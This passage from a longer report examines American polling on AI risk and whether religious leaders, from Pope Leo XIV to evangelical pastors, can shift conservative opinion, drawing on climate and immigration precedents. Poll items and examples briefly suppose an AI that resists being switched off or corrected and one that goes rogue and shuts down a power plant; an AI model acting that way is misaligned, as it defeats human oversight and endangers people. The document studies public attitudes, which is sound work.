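Republicans gave more positive answers to other questions about AI. In an April 2026 poll by Fox News, 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, as did 57% of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement and 52% of Catholics, compared with 43% of all voters. In late September the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults, and 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Republicans may have warmed to AI as Trump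 championed it, but these polls can't establish a trend, because they asked different questions and a person can like a technology while thinking it risky.

Practising Christians seem to see AI as both a threat and a benefit. *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports a November 2025 survey of 1,514 adults by Barna, a Christian research firm. Among practising Christians, 57% called AI a threat, the same share as among all adults, but 62% also said AI was making the world a better place, compared with 53% of all adults. Barna's research partner, Gloo, has a commercial interest in finding that Christians are open to AI. Barna's category of practising Christians also includes people of every political persuasion, not only conservatives.

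Lifeway Research, the Southern Baptist publisher's polling arm, surveyed a group closer to the conservative core. In September 2025, it asked 1,200 Protestants who attend church at least monthly whether they agreed with the sentence "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity." Lifeway's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 67% of those with evangelical beliefs agreed, compared with 55% of the rest. Lifeway counts people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agree with four statements, including that the Bible is their highest authority. Frequent attenders were slightly less likely than those who attended less often to say they weren't concerned (26% against 31%).

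This worry is about faith rather than loss of control, but it suggests that many listeners already partly agree with clergy who warn of idolatry. Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports a similar Barna result and adds that these Christians use AI anyway.

Religion does little to explain who worries about AI, though. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, tested how well personal traits predicted concern about AI. Only spirituality and being a woman had more than negligible predictive power, and the full model explained just 8% of the variation in concern.

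The Wisconsin team also asked about moral limits. Of the adults surveyed, 59% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 64% that it would make it too hard to say what is human. Only about 27% thought it wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, so many Americans share the clergy's unease about human dignity without concluding that AI development should stop.

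### Worry about catastrophe

Quinnipiac University published a national poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 September 2026, after a month of warnings from inside the AI industry. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is a low bar, because someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "somewhat".

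Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* ranks the dangers in the same order, so a priest who follows it will be close to what most of his parishioners already think.

The best evidence on Republicans' views on losing control of AI comes from the AP-NORC poll. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Labow found similar shares in both parties, so few Republicans need a pastor to persuade them that people should stay in charge of AI.

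A Seismic Foundation finding reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer seems to point the other way, since the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Seismic staff and others, describes a test that helps to interpret this finding. In October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this fifteen times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

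A test like this ranks messages by how well they get people to sign a petition or contact a representative, so one message must rank last even if everyone fears what it describes. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. That is about the same as the shares in Seismic's five-country survey who worried about AI's effect on relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). The test also predates the warnings of 2026.

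The paper's explanation is partly that people push away reminders of their own death. Churchgoers hear about death and judgement most weeks, so they might react differently. The researchers weighted their sample by age, education, region, gender and 2024 vote but not by religion, so their averages can't show whether churchgoers differ. They found that messages about weapons of mass destruction worked mainly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A preacher who wants to warn an older conservative congregation about catastrophe might do better to begin with an engineered plague than with an AI that resists being switched off.

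### Support for regulation

The most quoted figures on this question come from an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned an online poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 and published it alongside its Pro-Human AI Declaration. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. In the main pair, the first statement described humans in charge of AI, children protected, strong privacy rights, dispersed power and accountable companies. The second described fast progress, few heavy rules and markets deciding what works. Voters overall preferred the first by 80% to 10%, and Trump voters by 73% to 14%.

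The wording of the two statements favors the institute's side. The first combines several popular benefits and mentions no drawbacks, so a voter who cared only about protecting children had good reason to choose it. Opponents of regulation could have written a pair that favored their side, in which regulation delays cancer drugs and lets China take the lead.

Polls that mention a drawback to caution still find large majorities in favour of it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters chose careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The AI Policy Institute, another advocate, reported smaller majorities, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, for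 a formal government review before companies release their most advanced models (Fort Worth Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*).

Support for a halt is harder to measure. The Future of Life Institute found that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is scientific consensus that it can be developed safely, while 9% disagreed. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. The two polls asked about different systems, but agree-or-disagree questions also tend to draw weak support that people drop when offered a milder option.

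*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a poll of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, with extra samples in five Republican states and Michigan. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI. The institute is also an advocate, having opposed federal preemption of state AI laws and endorsed the Future of Life Institute's declaration.

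They also asked which harms should bring major fines. About 70% chose a chatbot that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% chose an AI system that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. Existential risk may be less persuasive than other messages as a slogan, but voters support major fines for a concrete loss of control about as much as for harm to a teenager.

Toscano and Stone also tested quotations with the speakers' names removed. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment" got the most agreement, at 60%. Senator Hawley's attack on AI as the enemy of the working man got 44%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's praise of AI as perhaps civilisation's best creation got 32%. Because respondents didn't know who was speaking, these results measure the appeal of the words and not a messenger effect. The pope's statement was also hard to disagree with.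 His name might have reduced agreement on the right, since PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250* found that 47% of Republicans view him favourably, while 79% view Trump favourably.

### Importance when voting

In a June 2026 Fox News poll, nearly eight in ten registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Voters in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) picked the biggest issue facing the country from a list of sixteen. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of another 3%, while 46% put the cost of living first or second.

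It is easier for a poll respondent to call an issue urgent than to put it ahead of the grocery bill. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, feared that self-driving trucks would take his job and brought up *The Terminator* unprompted, but he said there was nothing he could do to control the technology. Someone in his position needs another warning less than he needs a reason to think his vote matters on this issue.

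Toscano and Stone tried to measure the effect on votes directly. They told each respondent about a hypothetical Republican or Democratic candidate with a randomly chosen position on AI, then asked whether that position made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. In the states Trump won most heavily, voters of both parties reacted very badly to Republicans who backed preemption, though Republican voters in Democratic states rather liked them.

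The random assignment makes this good evidence about which positions please voters. It is weaker evidence that anyone would switch their vote, because respondents did not have to weigh AI against abortion or immigration, and Toscano and Stone advise caution about reported vote shifts.

An issue can influence politics even when few voters rank it highly. Only 2% of the voters Echelon surveyed named abortion first or second, yet it has shaped the politics of religious conservatives for decades, because a committed minority votes on it and churches keep bringing it up. Pew Research Center's *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (2026) found that abortion was among the topics churchgoers most often reported hearing about from clergy.

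### Pastors and the pulpit

Pastors are more worried about AI than their congregations. When Barna surveyed 442 Protestant pastors in December 2025, 72% called AI a threat, 15 points more than among practising Christians.

Many pastors use AI anyway, though estimates vary. In Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September 2025 telephone survey of 1,003 Protestant pastors, 42% used AI for ministry, most of them as an experiment, and 56% did not. Baptists were among the most reluctant, with 6% using it regularly. Yet Barna's *New Research* found that only 13% of pastors never use AI and that 24% use it to write or edit sermons. Lifeway asked only about ministry, which would leave out pastors who use AI only in their personal lives. Barna recruited its December sample online, which made it more likely to reach pastors comfortable with technology.

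Lifeway asked pastors whether they were concerned about errors, unreliable sources, bias and plagiarism in AI ministry tools. A pastor might have all of these concerns and still have no view on superintelligence.

Churchgoers are split on whether they want sermons about AI. In Lifeway's survey, 42% would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to it, 43% would not, and the rest were unsure. About half of those under 50 wanted one, compared with a third of those 65 and over, and 51% of Black churchgoers did, compared with 39% of white churchgoers. So demand is weakest among older white Protestants, a mainstay of the Republican vote. Lifeway's question was about biblical principles, and some who would welcome that sermon might not want one about a Senate bill.

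### What remains to be moved

Republicans need little persuading from religious leaders that AI is a concern or that humans should control it. They are more divided over the pace of AI development. In September 2026, nearly half did not think AI was developing too fast, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competition with China highly important. A pastor who wants them to accept a slowdown has to address that competition, which few of the religious texts do.

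More people may be undecided about preemption. Toscano and Stone found that Republican voters nationally were close to neutral about candidates who support it, even though most voters want states to be free to regulate. Many may not realize that preemption would limit that freedom. The parties haven't settled the matter for them either, since Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agree with neither party on AI policy.

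The widest gap is between how many people worry about AI and how many consider it a priority. Local pastors could help close it by raising the subject week after week. Evidence of success would be a rise in the 4% who name AI among the country's two biggest problems, or calls to a senator's office before a vote. Another poll in which three quarters of Americans say they are worried would be very weak evidence that the gap had narrowed.

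## Do religious leaders change conservative minds?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether religious leaders change people's opinions about AI. Researchers could easily run one by showing the same warning about advanced AI to randomly assigned groups of conservatives, telling one group that a pope wrote it, another that a Baptist pastor did, and a third that the writer worked for an organisation funded by effective altruists. Since every group would read the same words, any difference in their opinions afterwards would be a messenger effect.

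The closest experiment on AI varied the wording of a message rather than the speaker. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers surveyed people about AI before and after they read a randomly assigned briefing packet. The packets differed in the technology they covered and in whether they described it in human terms. The same design would work if the packets varied the named speaker instead of the wording. Until someone runs that test, the best evidence comes from research on climate change, immigration and vaccines, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

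### Two ways to react to a leader

People tend to believe speakers who seem to share their values. A conservative Catholic may be unable to judge a claim about climate science, or about an AI model that resists correction, but she knows whether the speaker belongs to her church. If religious leaders persuade through trust based on shared identity, a message should work better from an insider than from an outsider, and best on the group's most devoted members. Delivering the message also should not lower the leader's standing.

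If identity-protective reasoning is at work, by contrast, agreeing with the pope may set the same Catholic against her political friends and the broadcasters she listens to. She can easily escape that discomfort by deciding that the pope is a fine teacher of theology who knows nothing about this subject. Her opinion doesn't change, and she thinks less of the pope's judgement. On this account, conservatives who hear the message should end up no closer to it than those who do not, and perhaps further away. They should also rate the leader as less credible on that topic, especially if their party has already taken a position on it.

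A listener can feel both loyalties at once, and researchers call such a person cross-pressured. The two explanations can therefore both be true. In practice, the outcome depends on which loyalty is stronger on a given subject.

### Pope Francis and climate change

On 18 June 2015 Pope Francis released *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical on the environment. He wrote that there was a solid scientific consensus that the climate was warming, and that Christians had a duty to protect the earth. This is the nearest precedent for Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, because Francis also took a position on a technical subject that divided American Catholics. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier Pew figures showing that 62% of Catholic Democrats believed in human-caused climate change, compared with 24% of Catholic Republicans.

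The most encouraging evidence comes from *The Francis Effect* (2015), a report from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication. Edward Maibach and colleagues surveyed the same 905 adults in the spring of 2015 and again in October, shortly after Pope Francis visited the United States. Among the 222 Catholics, the share certain that global warming was happening rose 13 points to 44%, as Commonweal reported. Among all the adults, it rose 6 points to 40%. Catholics also became more likely to call warming a major moral issue, but the share who blamed human activity did not change. When asked directly whether the pope had influenced their views, 35% of Catholics said yes, most of them only "a little", and half said not at all.

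A survey like this can't separate the pope's influence from everything else that happened between spring and October. The larger rise among Catholics is better evidence of his influence, since other Americans experienced the same events. But with 222 Catholics, each percentage has a margin of error of six or seven points. These figures also combine Catholics of both parties, so Democrats may account for most of the rise.

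Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, apparently used the same survey to compare Catholics who attended church at least weekly with everyone else. The weekly attenders moved further towards wanting Congress, the president, companies and citizens to do more about warming, a statistically significant difference. They also moved further towards seeing warming as a religious issue, and those who had started as sceptics became more certain that it was real, but both results narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups must have been small. If a third of the Catholics in the survey attended weekly, there were about 75 weekly attenders, of whom perhaps fifteen or twenty were sceptics.

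Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that people who had become more certain that warming was real tended to want more done about it, while those who had only come to see it as a religious issue changed their policy views much less. Beliefs about warming and policy views shifted over the same months in the same people, so the data cannot prove that one change caused the other. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that moral appeals are what a pope does best.

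Li and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after interviewing 2,755 people by telephone, about half just before the encyclical appeared and half in the two weeks after. Their sample included extra Catholics. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than conservatives who had not. Catholics followed the same pattern. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical also considered Francis less credible on the moral duty to address climate change, as identity-protective reasoning would predict.

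The differences were small. The coefficient for political leaning itself was −0.32, and the extra polarisation among people who had heard of the encyclical was −0.11. The encyclical may not have caused that extra polarisation. People with strong views follow the news more closely, so conservatives who already dismissed climate change were more likely to have heard that the pope disagreed. Some may have heard this from Rush Limbaugh, one of several radio hosts who described the pope's criticism of capitalism as sympathy for Marxism.

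Li and colleagues interviewed 602 people both before and after the release of Pope Francis's climate encyclical. The 175 who learned of it in between did not become significantly more polarised about the climate, and most people's opinions barely moved. Conservatives did still mark down the pope's credibility, though Catholics seemed less willing to do so. The evidence is therefore weak that Francis pushed conservatives away from his position, but stronger that they protected their opinions by trusting him less on this subject.

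Asheley Landrum and colleagues published a further analysis in 2017, using what seems to be the same group of 602, so it is not independent confirmation. They found no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was. Liberals who were already concerned did agree more with Francis that climate change would hurt the poor most. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), where several of the researchers worked, they concluded that people accepted or rejected the message depending on how credible they found the pope, and that conservative ideology undermined his credibility.

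Catholic politicians had shown them how to do this. Jeb Bush, then running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope, and the former senator Rick Santorum suggested leaving science to scientists. Both could say that the subject lay outside Francis's competence without attacking him as a religious leader. That objection would be at least as easy to make about superintelligence.

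### What happens when people see only the pope

Experiments have had more encouraging results. *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change* (Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues, 2017) reports on an online survey of 1,212 American adults in May 2016, eleven months after the encyclical, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*. Half of them saw a photograph of Francis with a sentence about his call to address climate change, and said how much they had heard about it. This group was more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was clear among Republicans. Seeing the pope also increased Democrats' sense of personal responsibility for causing and reducing climate change, whereas Republicans could apparently accept that the issue was moral without concluding that they had to act.

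The effect was stronger among people who already knew the pope's position, which suggests the photograph reminded them of it more than it persuaded them. Because no group read the same sentence attributed to someone else, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect was due to Francis himself.

Buckley (2020), in *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division*, came closer to isolating the effect of the messenger. In late 2015 he gave a representative sample of American Catholic voters either a message from Francis or a similar one from unnamed environmental leaders. Francis influenced conservatives and very religious Catholics, but no differently from other Catholics. People's existing opinion of Francis's leadership mattered much more. A pope can therefore influence conservatives who already like him, but his title does not seem to persuade the rest.

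Schuldt's Republicans moved towards the pope's view while Li's conservatives seemed to move away from it, but the two studies differed in both method and what they measured. Schuldt and colleagues decided at random who would see the pope, so the people who saw him did not differ beforehand from those who did not. Li and colleagues had to compare people who had come across the news with people who had missed it. Schuldt's study measured whether people saw climate change as a moral issue, while Li's measured whether they accepted that humans cause it. The second is much harder for a conservative to accept, because his party has spent years disputing it.

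Timing probably also mattered. Li's interviewers called during the two weeks when conservative commentators were attacking the encyclical, and by the following May the argument had died down. Participants in experiments also answer moments after seeing the message, before anyone can rebut it.

A national survey can also miss a real effect if few people hear the message. Of the people Li interviewed after the release, 29% had heard of the encyclical. If everyone who had heard of it had moved five points on a 100-point scale, the national average would have shifted by about one and a half points, too little for most surveys to detect.

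An experiment therefore estimates a leader's influence on listeners who hear him without interruption, while a survey estimates the influence that remains after his opponents have replied. Opponents will reply to a papal document on AI, so the survey estimate is more relevant to it. A Sunday sermon is closer to the experiment, since a congregation listens to its pastor for half an hour without hearing a reply. But few Catholics heard about *Laudato Si'* that way. Li and colleagues cite a July 2015 poll in which 40% of American Catholics knew of the encyclical, and only 23% of those, or about one in eleven American Catholics overall, had heard about it at Mass.

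### Evangelicals and immigration

The best evidence of religious leaders changing Republicans' minds comes from the Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition of nearly 150 prominent evangelicals who campaigned for immigration reform in 2013. Russell Moore, then at the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, spoke for it in Washington. The coalition made religious arguments for a position that most Republicans opposed, and it bought radio ads in only some states.

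Political scientist Paul Djupe expected it to change at least a few minds. His earlier work on religious persuasion includes *Evangelizing the environment* (2010), written with Gregory Gwiasda, which looks at how the process behind a decision affects evangelicals' response to political arguments about the environment.

Margolis (2018), in *How far does social group influence reach?*, tested the campaign by tracking the same people's opinions during it and by running a national experiment that used the coalition's own language. She concluded that the religious message influenced attitudes and that the messenger mattered to evangelical voters (quoted in Djupe 2017). Evangelical Republicans became more supportive of immigration reform over time, while other Republicans became less supportive. The Christian Post reported in *Evangelical Ads Changed Attitudes on Immigration, Study Finds* that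 white evangelical Republicans moved most in the states where the coalition had bought advertisements, and called the campaign's success modest.

This evidence is stronger than most of the climate evidence. Both groups of Republicans saw the same national news, so the news alone does not easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. The campaign chose where to advertise and may have picked states where evangelicals were already open to reform, but the experiment does not have that weakness. Together, the campaign and the experiment support the idea that people trust messengers who share their identity, on a subject where their party was pushing for the opposite position.

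In a national experiment, political scientists also gave white evangelical Republicans a message that presented welcoming refugees as a Christian value. The message made participants more favourable to refugees on some measures but not on others. Participants who were more committed to their evangelical identity shifted more, and strong Republicans did not resist the message more than weaker ones. The experiment varied the argument and not the speaker, but it suggests that a strong party identity does not necessarily stop people from responding to an appeal to faith.

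However, the message did not spread through pastors. Djupe and Brian Calfano asked nearly 400 clergy from five denominations, including Southern Baptists, whether they had heard of the Evangelical Immigration Table. On average, 5.5% had. The share was no higher in states where the advertisements had aired, and it was only 11% among clergy who were very active on immigration. Most invited clergy never replied, so the exact percentage is unreliable. But those who did reply were probably more interested in politics, so the true share may have been lower.

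More than 30% of the same clergy had taken some political action in favour of immigration reform, and many had independently used religious arguments like the coalition's. They were sympathetic but had not heard from the leaders in Washington. The Moore and Rodriguez letter to Trump and the Rome statement on superintelligence could also fail to reach local clergy, since famous names do not ensure that a pastor in Alabama has seen the text or preached on it.

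### A scientist who is also a Christian

In *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, Chu, Pink and Willer (2021) tried to avoid doubts about a religious leader's competence by using an expert as the messenger and telling people about his faith.

In May and June 2021, researchers recruited 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians who were at least moderately religious. All read a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, watched a video in which he answered questions about COVID-19 vaccines, and read a short essay on doctors' support for vaccination. For a randomly chosen group, the biography also identified Collins as a Christian, the video opened with him declaring his trust in Jesus, and the essay included figures on how many medical experts are people of faith.

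On 100-point scales, these additions raised participants' trust in Collins by 8.4 points and their belief that he shared their values by 14.2, but their intention to get vaccinated by only 1.45. The effects on trust and vaccination intentions were larger among more religious participants, as we would expect if shared identity builds trust. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether participants later got vaccinated, so the effect on behaviour may have been smaller than the effect on intentions.

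People can come to like and trust a speaker without becoming more likely to do what he asks, such as call a senator. AI safety groups that judge their outreach by how warmly a congregation receives a visitor may therefore overestimate its effect on what people do.

Even so, the approach suits AI well. A Christian engineer who has trained large models can explain how control might fail and also pray with the congregation, and a politician would find it harder to tell her to leave science to scientists. Chu and colleagues suggested that groups such as BioLogos, whose representative later signed the Rome statement, might be effective advocates for vaccines. No pastor took part in the experiment, so it does not show that a pastor would do worse.

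### A worked example

The effect of a warning on a whole audience depends on how many people hear it, and on how those who trust the leader and those who react against him change their minds:

Net change = share who hear × (share who trust × their shift towards the leader − share who react × their shift away).

Suppose Leo XIV warns Catholic Republicans about loss of control over advanced AI. In this hypothetical example, those who trust him move five points towards his view on a 100-point scale, those who react against him move five points away, and the rest don't move. Five points is a generous assumption, more than three times the effect Chu and colleagues measured on vaccination intentions.

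The example takes the share of people who hear the message from 2015 figures. Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015) reports that 18% of American Catholics had heard Francis's views on warming discussed in church and 56% had come across them in the media. The example uses Pope Leo's popularity to represent trust. Pew Research Center's *More Catholic Democrats than Republicans View Pope Leo Favorably* (2026) reports that 84% of Catholic Republicans had a favourable view of him in August 2025 and 6% an unfavourable one, compared with 72% and 22% by the beginning of June 2026. The last two rows of the table are invented to show what could happen if Republican leaders attacked the pope over AI.

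| Illustrative case | Hear | Trust | React | Shift away | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In church, popularity of August 2025 | 18% | 84% | 6% | 5 points | +0.70 |
| In church, popularity of June 2026 | 18% | 72% | 22% | 5 points | +0.45 |
| In the media, popularity of June 2026 | 56% | 72% | 22% | 5 points | +1.40 |
| In the media, after party attacks | 56% | 40% | 50% | 5 points | −0.28 |
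| The same, but critics keep their opinion | 56% | 40% | 50% | none | +1.12 |

In the second row, for instance, people who trust Leo add 3.6 points (72% of five), and people who react against him subtract 1.1 (22% of five). The average listener therefore moves 2.5 points, but only 18% of the audience hears the message, so the audience as a whole moves 0.45 points.

Leo's loss of popularity since August 2025 cuts the effect by about a third. Wider publicity triples the effect if trust outweighs negative reaction, but increases the damage if the reaction is stronger. A campaign would therefore do well to test its message on a small group before paying to spread it.

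The last two rows differ only in how the critics respond. The warning backfires if they move away from the pope's position. If they keep their opinion and only think less of him, it still does some good, although he will find it harder to persuade them next time. Li's smaller panel fits the second outcome better, since its conservatives thought less of the pope afterward without clearly changing their views on the climate.

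The example probably overstates trust, because a Catholic can like the pope and still not want his advice on AI. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy report that in 2015, on a four-point scale of trust in Francis as a source on global warming, regularly attending Catholics gave him 2.83 and everyone else gave him 2.53, a difference that was not statistically significant.

An average also doesn't show whether a few people were moved to act. Teresa Myers and colleagues, whose work Schonfeld and Winter-Levy cite, concluded in 2017 that exposure to the pope's climate message had led Americans who were already convinced to engage in some forms of activism. For AI, prompting people who already agree to act may matter more than the average effect, because most conservatives already want humans to stay in control of AI but few vote on the issue.

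### How AI differs from climate and immigration

By 2015, Americans' views on climate change largely followed party lines. Climate Home News' *Pope’s climate essay won’t convince Trump, it didn’t even work on Catholics* described it as the issue that most divided left and right in the United States, ahead of gun control and abortion. A conservative who agreed with Pope Francis on climate was therefore breaking with his party. Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI, so a conservative can agree with a bishop that it is dangerous without doing so. Identity-protective reasoning should therefore be weaker on AI, at least for general warnings.

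Conservative resistance could be stronger for particular policies, because a pastor who asks for a treaty or defends state AI laws is asking Republicans to disagree with Trump. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about AI systems that might have experiences of their own. Among the public, people further to the right were less likely to want governments to regulate such systems now, while more religious people were more likely to support regulation and bans. These are correlations on an unusual question, but they suggest that religious conservatives have reasons to go either way, and that faith and party don't yet align on AI as they do on abortion.

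AI is also a newer subject than climate change. In Li's panel, people's concern about climate change before the encyclical predicted their concern afterwards very well, because most had made up their minds years earlier. Many Americans have thought much less about losing control of AI, so a leader who raises it may be giving them their first opinion on it. Such opinions can also be easy to reverse. A congregation that first hears about superintelligence from its pastor may next hear from a politician that the pastor has been misled.

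On some questions, religious leaders may have few minds left to change. ACS Technologies (2026), which sells software to churches, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026 and reported that many Catholics already thought AI should serve people and not replace them. Leo's encyclical came out two months later, so a survey that finds Catholics agreeing with him on this now cannot show that he persuaded them. Researchers who want to measure his influence will need to ask about more demanding positions, such as whether companies should stop training a model they can't reliably control.

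Francis could also point to a broad scientific consensus that the planet was warming, and in Schonfeld and Winter-Levy's analysis, belief in the facts was associated with support for action. Today's leaders have no such consensus on AI. A pastor can truthfully say that many researchers fear losing control of advanced AI, but a sceptic can name others who do not. Clergy who rely on the moral argument alone would be using the appeal that seemed to do less for climate policy, unless they can show that it is wrong to build such a system while experts still disagree about the risk. The Vatican's account of human responsibility might support that argument.

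## How have American conservatives received these messages?

Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he looked forward to Pope Leo XIV's guidance on AI. Vance was in Rome for Leo's inaugural Mass. He said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the changes ahead and added, "I think the Church is" (Catholic World Report, 2025). In the same interview, he explained why, as vice president, he cannot simply "do everything the Holy Father tells me" (Catholic News Agency, 2025).

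Three months earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. He can hold both views if the Church supplies principles and leaves policy to the government. Republicans can then welcome a pope's comments on AI without doing anything he asks.

### A friendly letter and a deleted meme

Conservative media responded favorably to the letter that the Reverends Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent to Trump that same month. Fox News put the pastors' praise for Trump's leadership ahead of their caution, and linked their concerns to Leo's comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution. NewsBusters' *‘Divine Providence’ Ordained Trump to Guide and Constrain AI, Faith Leaders Say* (2025) listed their recommendations without disputing any of them. Its only criticism was of Elon Musk, whom the pastors had cited as a voice of warning while he was promoting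 a humanoid robot.

Moore had made the letter easy to like. He told The Christian Post that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist", and he blamed "bad, paranoid policy" for stopping nuclear power in the United States for 30 years. Opponents of a halt to superintelligence could use the nuclear example at least as well as supporters of a halt.

The technology investor Marc Andreessen was less polite to the pope. Leo posted on X that the Church called on all builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment". The Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Thinks It's Bigger Than God* (2025) dates the post to Friday 7 November 2025. Andreessen reposted the message with a picture of a sceptical-looking journalist from a widely shared interview with the actress Sydney Sweeney. He deleted his repost after a weekend of complaints.

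Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) found that people complained about the post for different reasons. Some were Christians who objected to mockery of the pope, and others disliked Andreessen. Many users defended him, including one who called the pope a "commie traitor". Arguments on X are a poor sample of public opinion, but the pope's call for moral discernment also did far better than Andreessen's praise of AI in Toscano and Stone's test of unattributed quotations.

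### The quarrel over Iran

Before Leo published his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Trump had already clashed with him over the war in Iran. Leo had criticised the war, and in April 2026 Trump called him "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy", as Fortune (2026) reported. On 4 May Trump told the Salem News Channel that Leo thought it was fine for Iran to have a nuclear weapon, a claim that National Catholic Reporter (2026) called false. Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited the pope a few days later.

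Vance told Fox News in April that the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and leave public policy to the president. But soon afterwards, PBS reported, he said onstage in Georgia that he welcomed Leo's comments even when he disagreed with them.

Leo's favourable rating among Catholic Republicans fell by 12 points between Pew's surveys of August 2025 and early June 2026. The dispute over Iran is the likelier cause, because Trump had been attacking the pope for about seven weeks by the second survey, while the encyclical had been out for only about one. But the surveys were nine months apart, so they don't show when the fall happened or how the encyclical affected his standing. Nearly three quarters of Catholic Republicans still viewed Leo favourably, even though Trump had accused him of endangering Catholics.

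Republicans as a whole are cooler towards the pope, and fewer than half viewed him favourably in PRRI's poll. But most Republicans are not Catholic, and many of those who didn't view him favourably may have had no opinion of him.

### The administration answers in several voices

The White House does not seem to have issued a formal response to *Magnifica Humanitas*, and the officials who spoke about it disagreed. A week before its release, Vance predicted it would contain "a lot of insights", some of which he might not share. On 26 May, the day after the release, he told NBC News he had read "bits and pieces" and that it sounded "very profound" (America Magazine, 2026).

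Vance even praised the passage on war, where he had most reason to disagree. In April he invoked the Church's just war theory when discussing the conflict with Iran, and the chairman of the American bishops' doctrine committee responded with a statement defending Church teaching. In the passage, Leo called the theory "outdated", partly because humanity has better tools than force, such as diplomacy and forgiveness. Vance took this to mean that new weapons require an updated doctrine, a reading that is much easier for a government at war to accept. Within days he had quoted the encyclical to Air Force cadets, according to *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter that strongly supports the pope.

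Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was dismissive. On 26 May, Fox Business host Maria Bartiromo asked him why the pope was commenting on AI. Burgum replied that he hadn't known "tech editorializing was part of the role of being Pope", as quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for ‘Editorializing’ About AI*. He then moved on to electricity prices and the need to get things built.

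David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, praised Leo's attention to human dignity. He then asked how anyone would stop a government with sweeping power over AI from using it to censor and control citizens. He called this "the real alignment problem", borrowing the researchers' term for the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

Republican senators seem to have said little about the encyclical in public. The bishops' staff discuss it alongside bills on AI and children's safety sponsored by Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, but both senators introduced their bills before Leo wrote it. Anthony Granado, who meets political leaders on the bishops' behalf, said that everyone he had talked to was "excited about Pope Leo", according to National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. Politicians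 are usually courteous to a bishop's representative, so their reported excitement is weak evidence of how they will vote.

### Too fond of regulation

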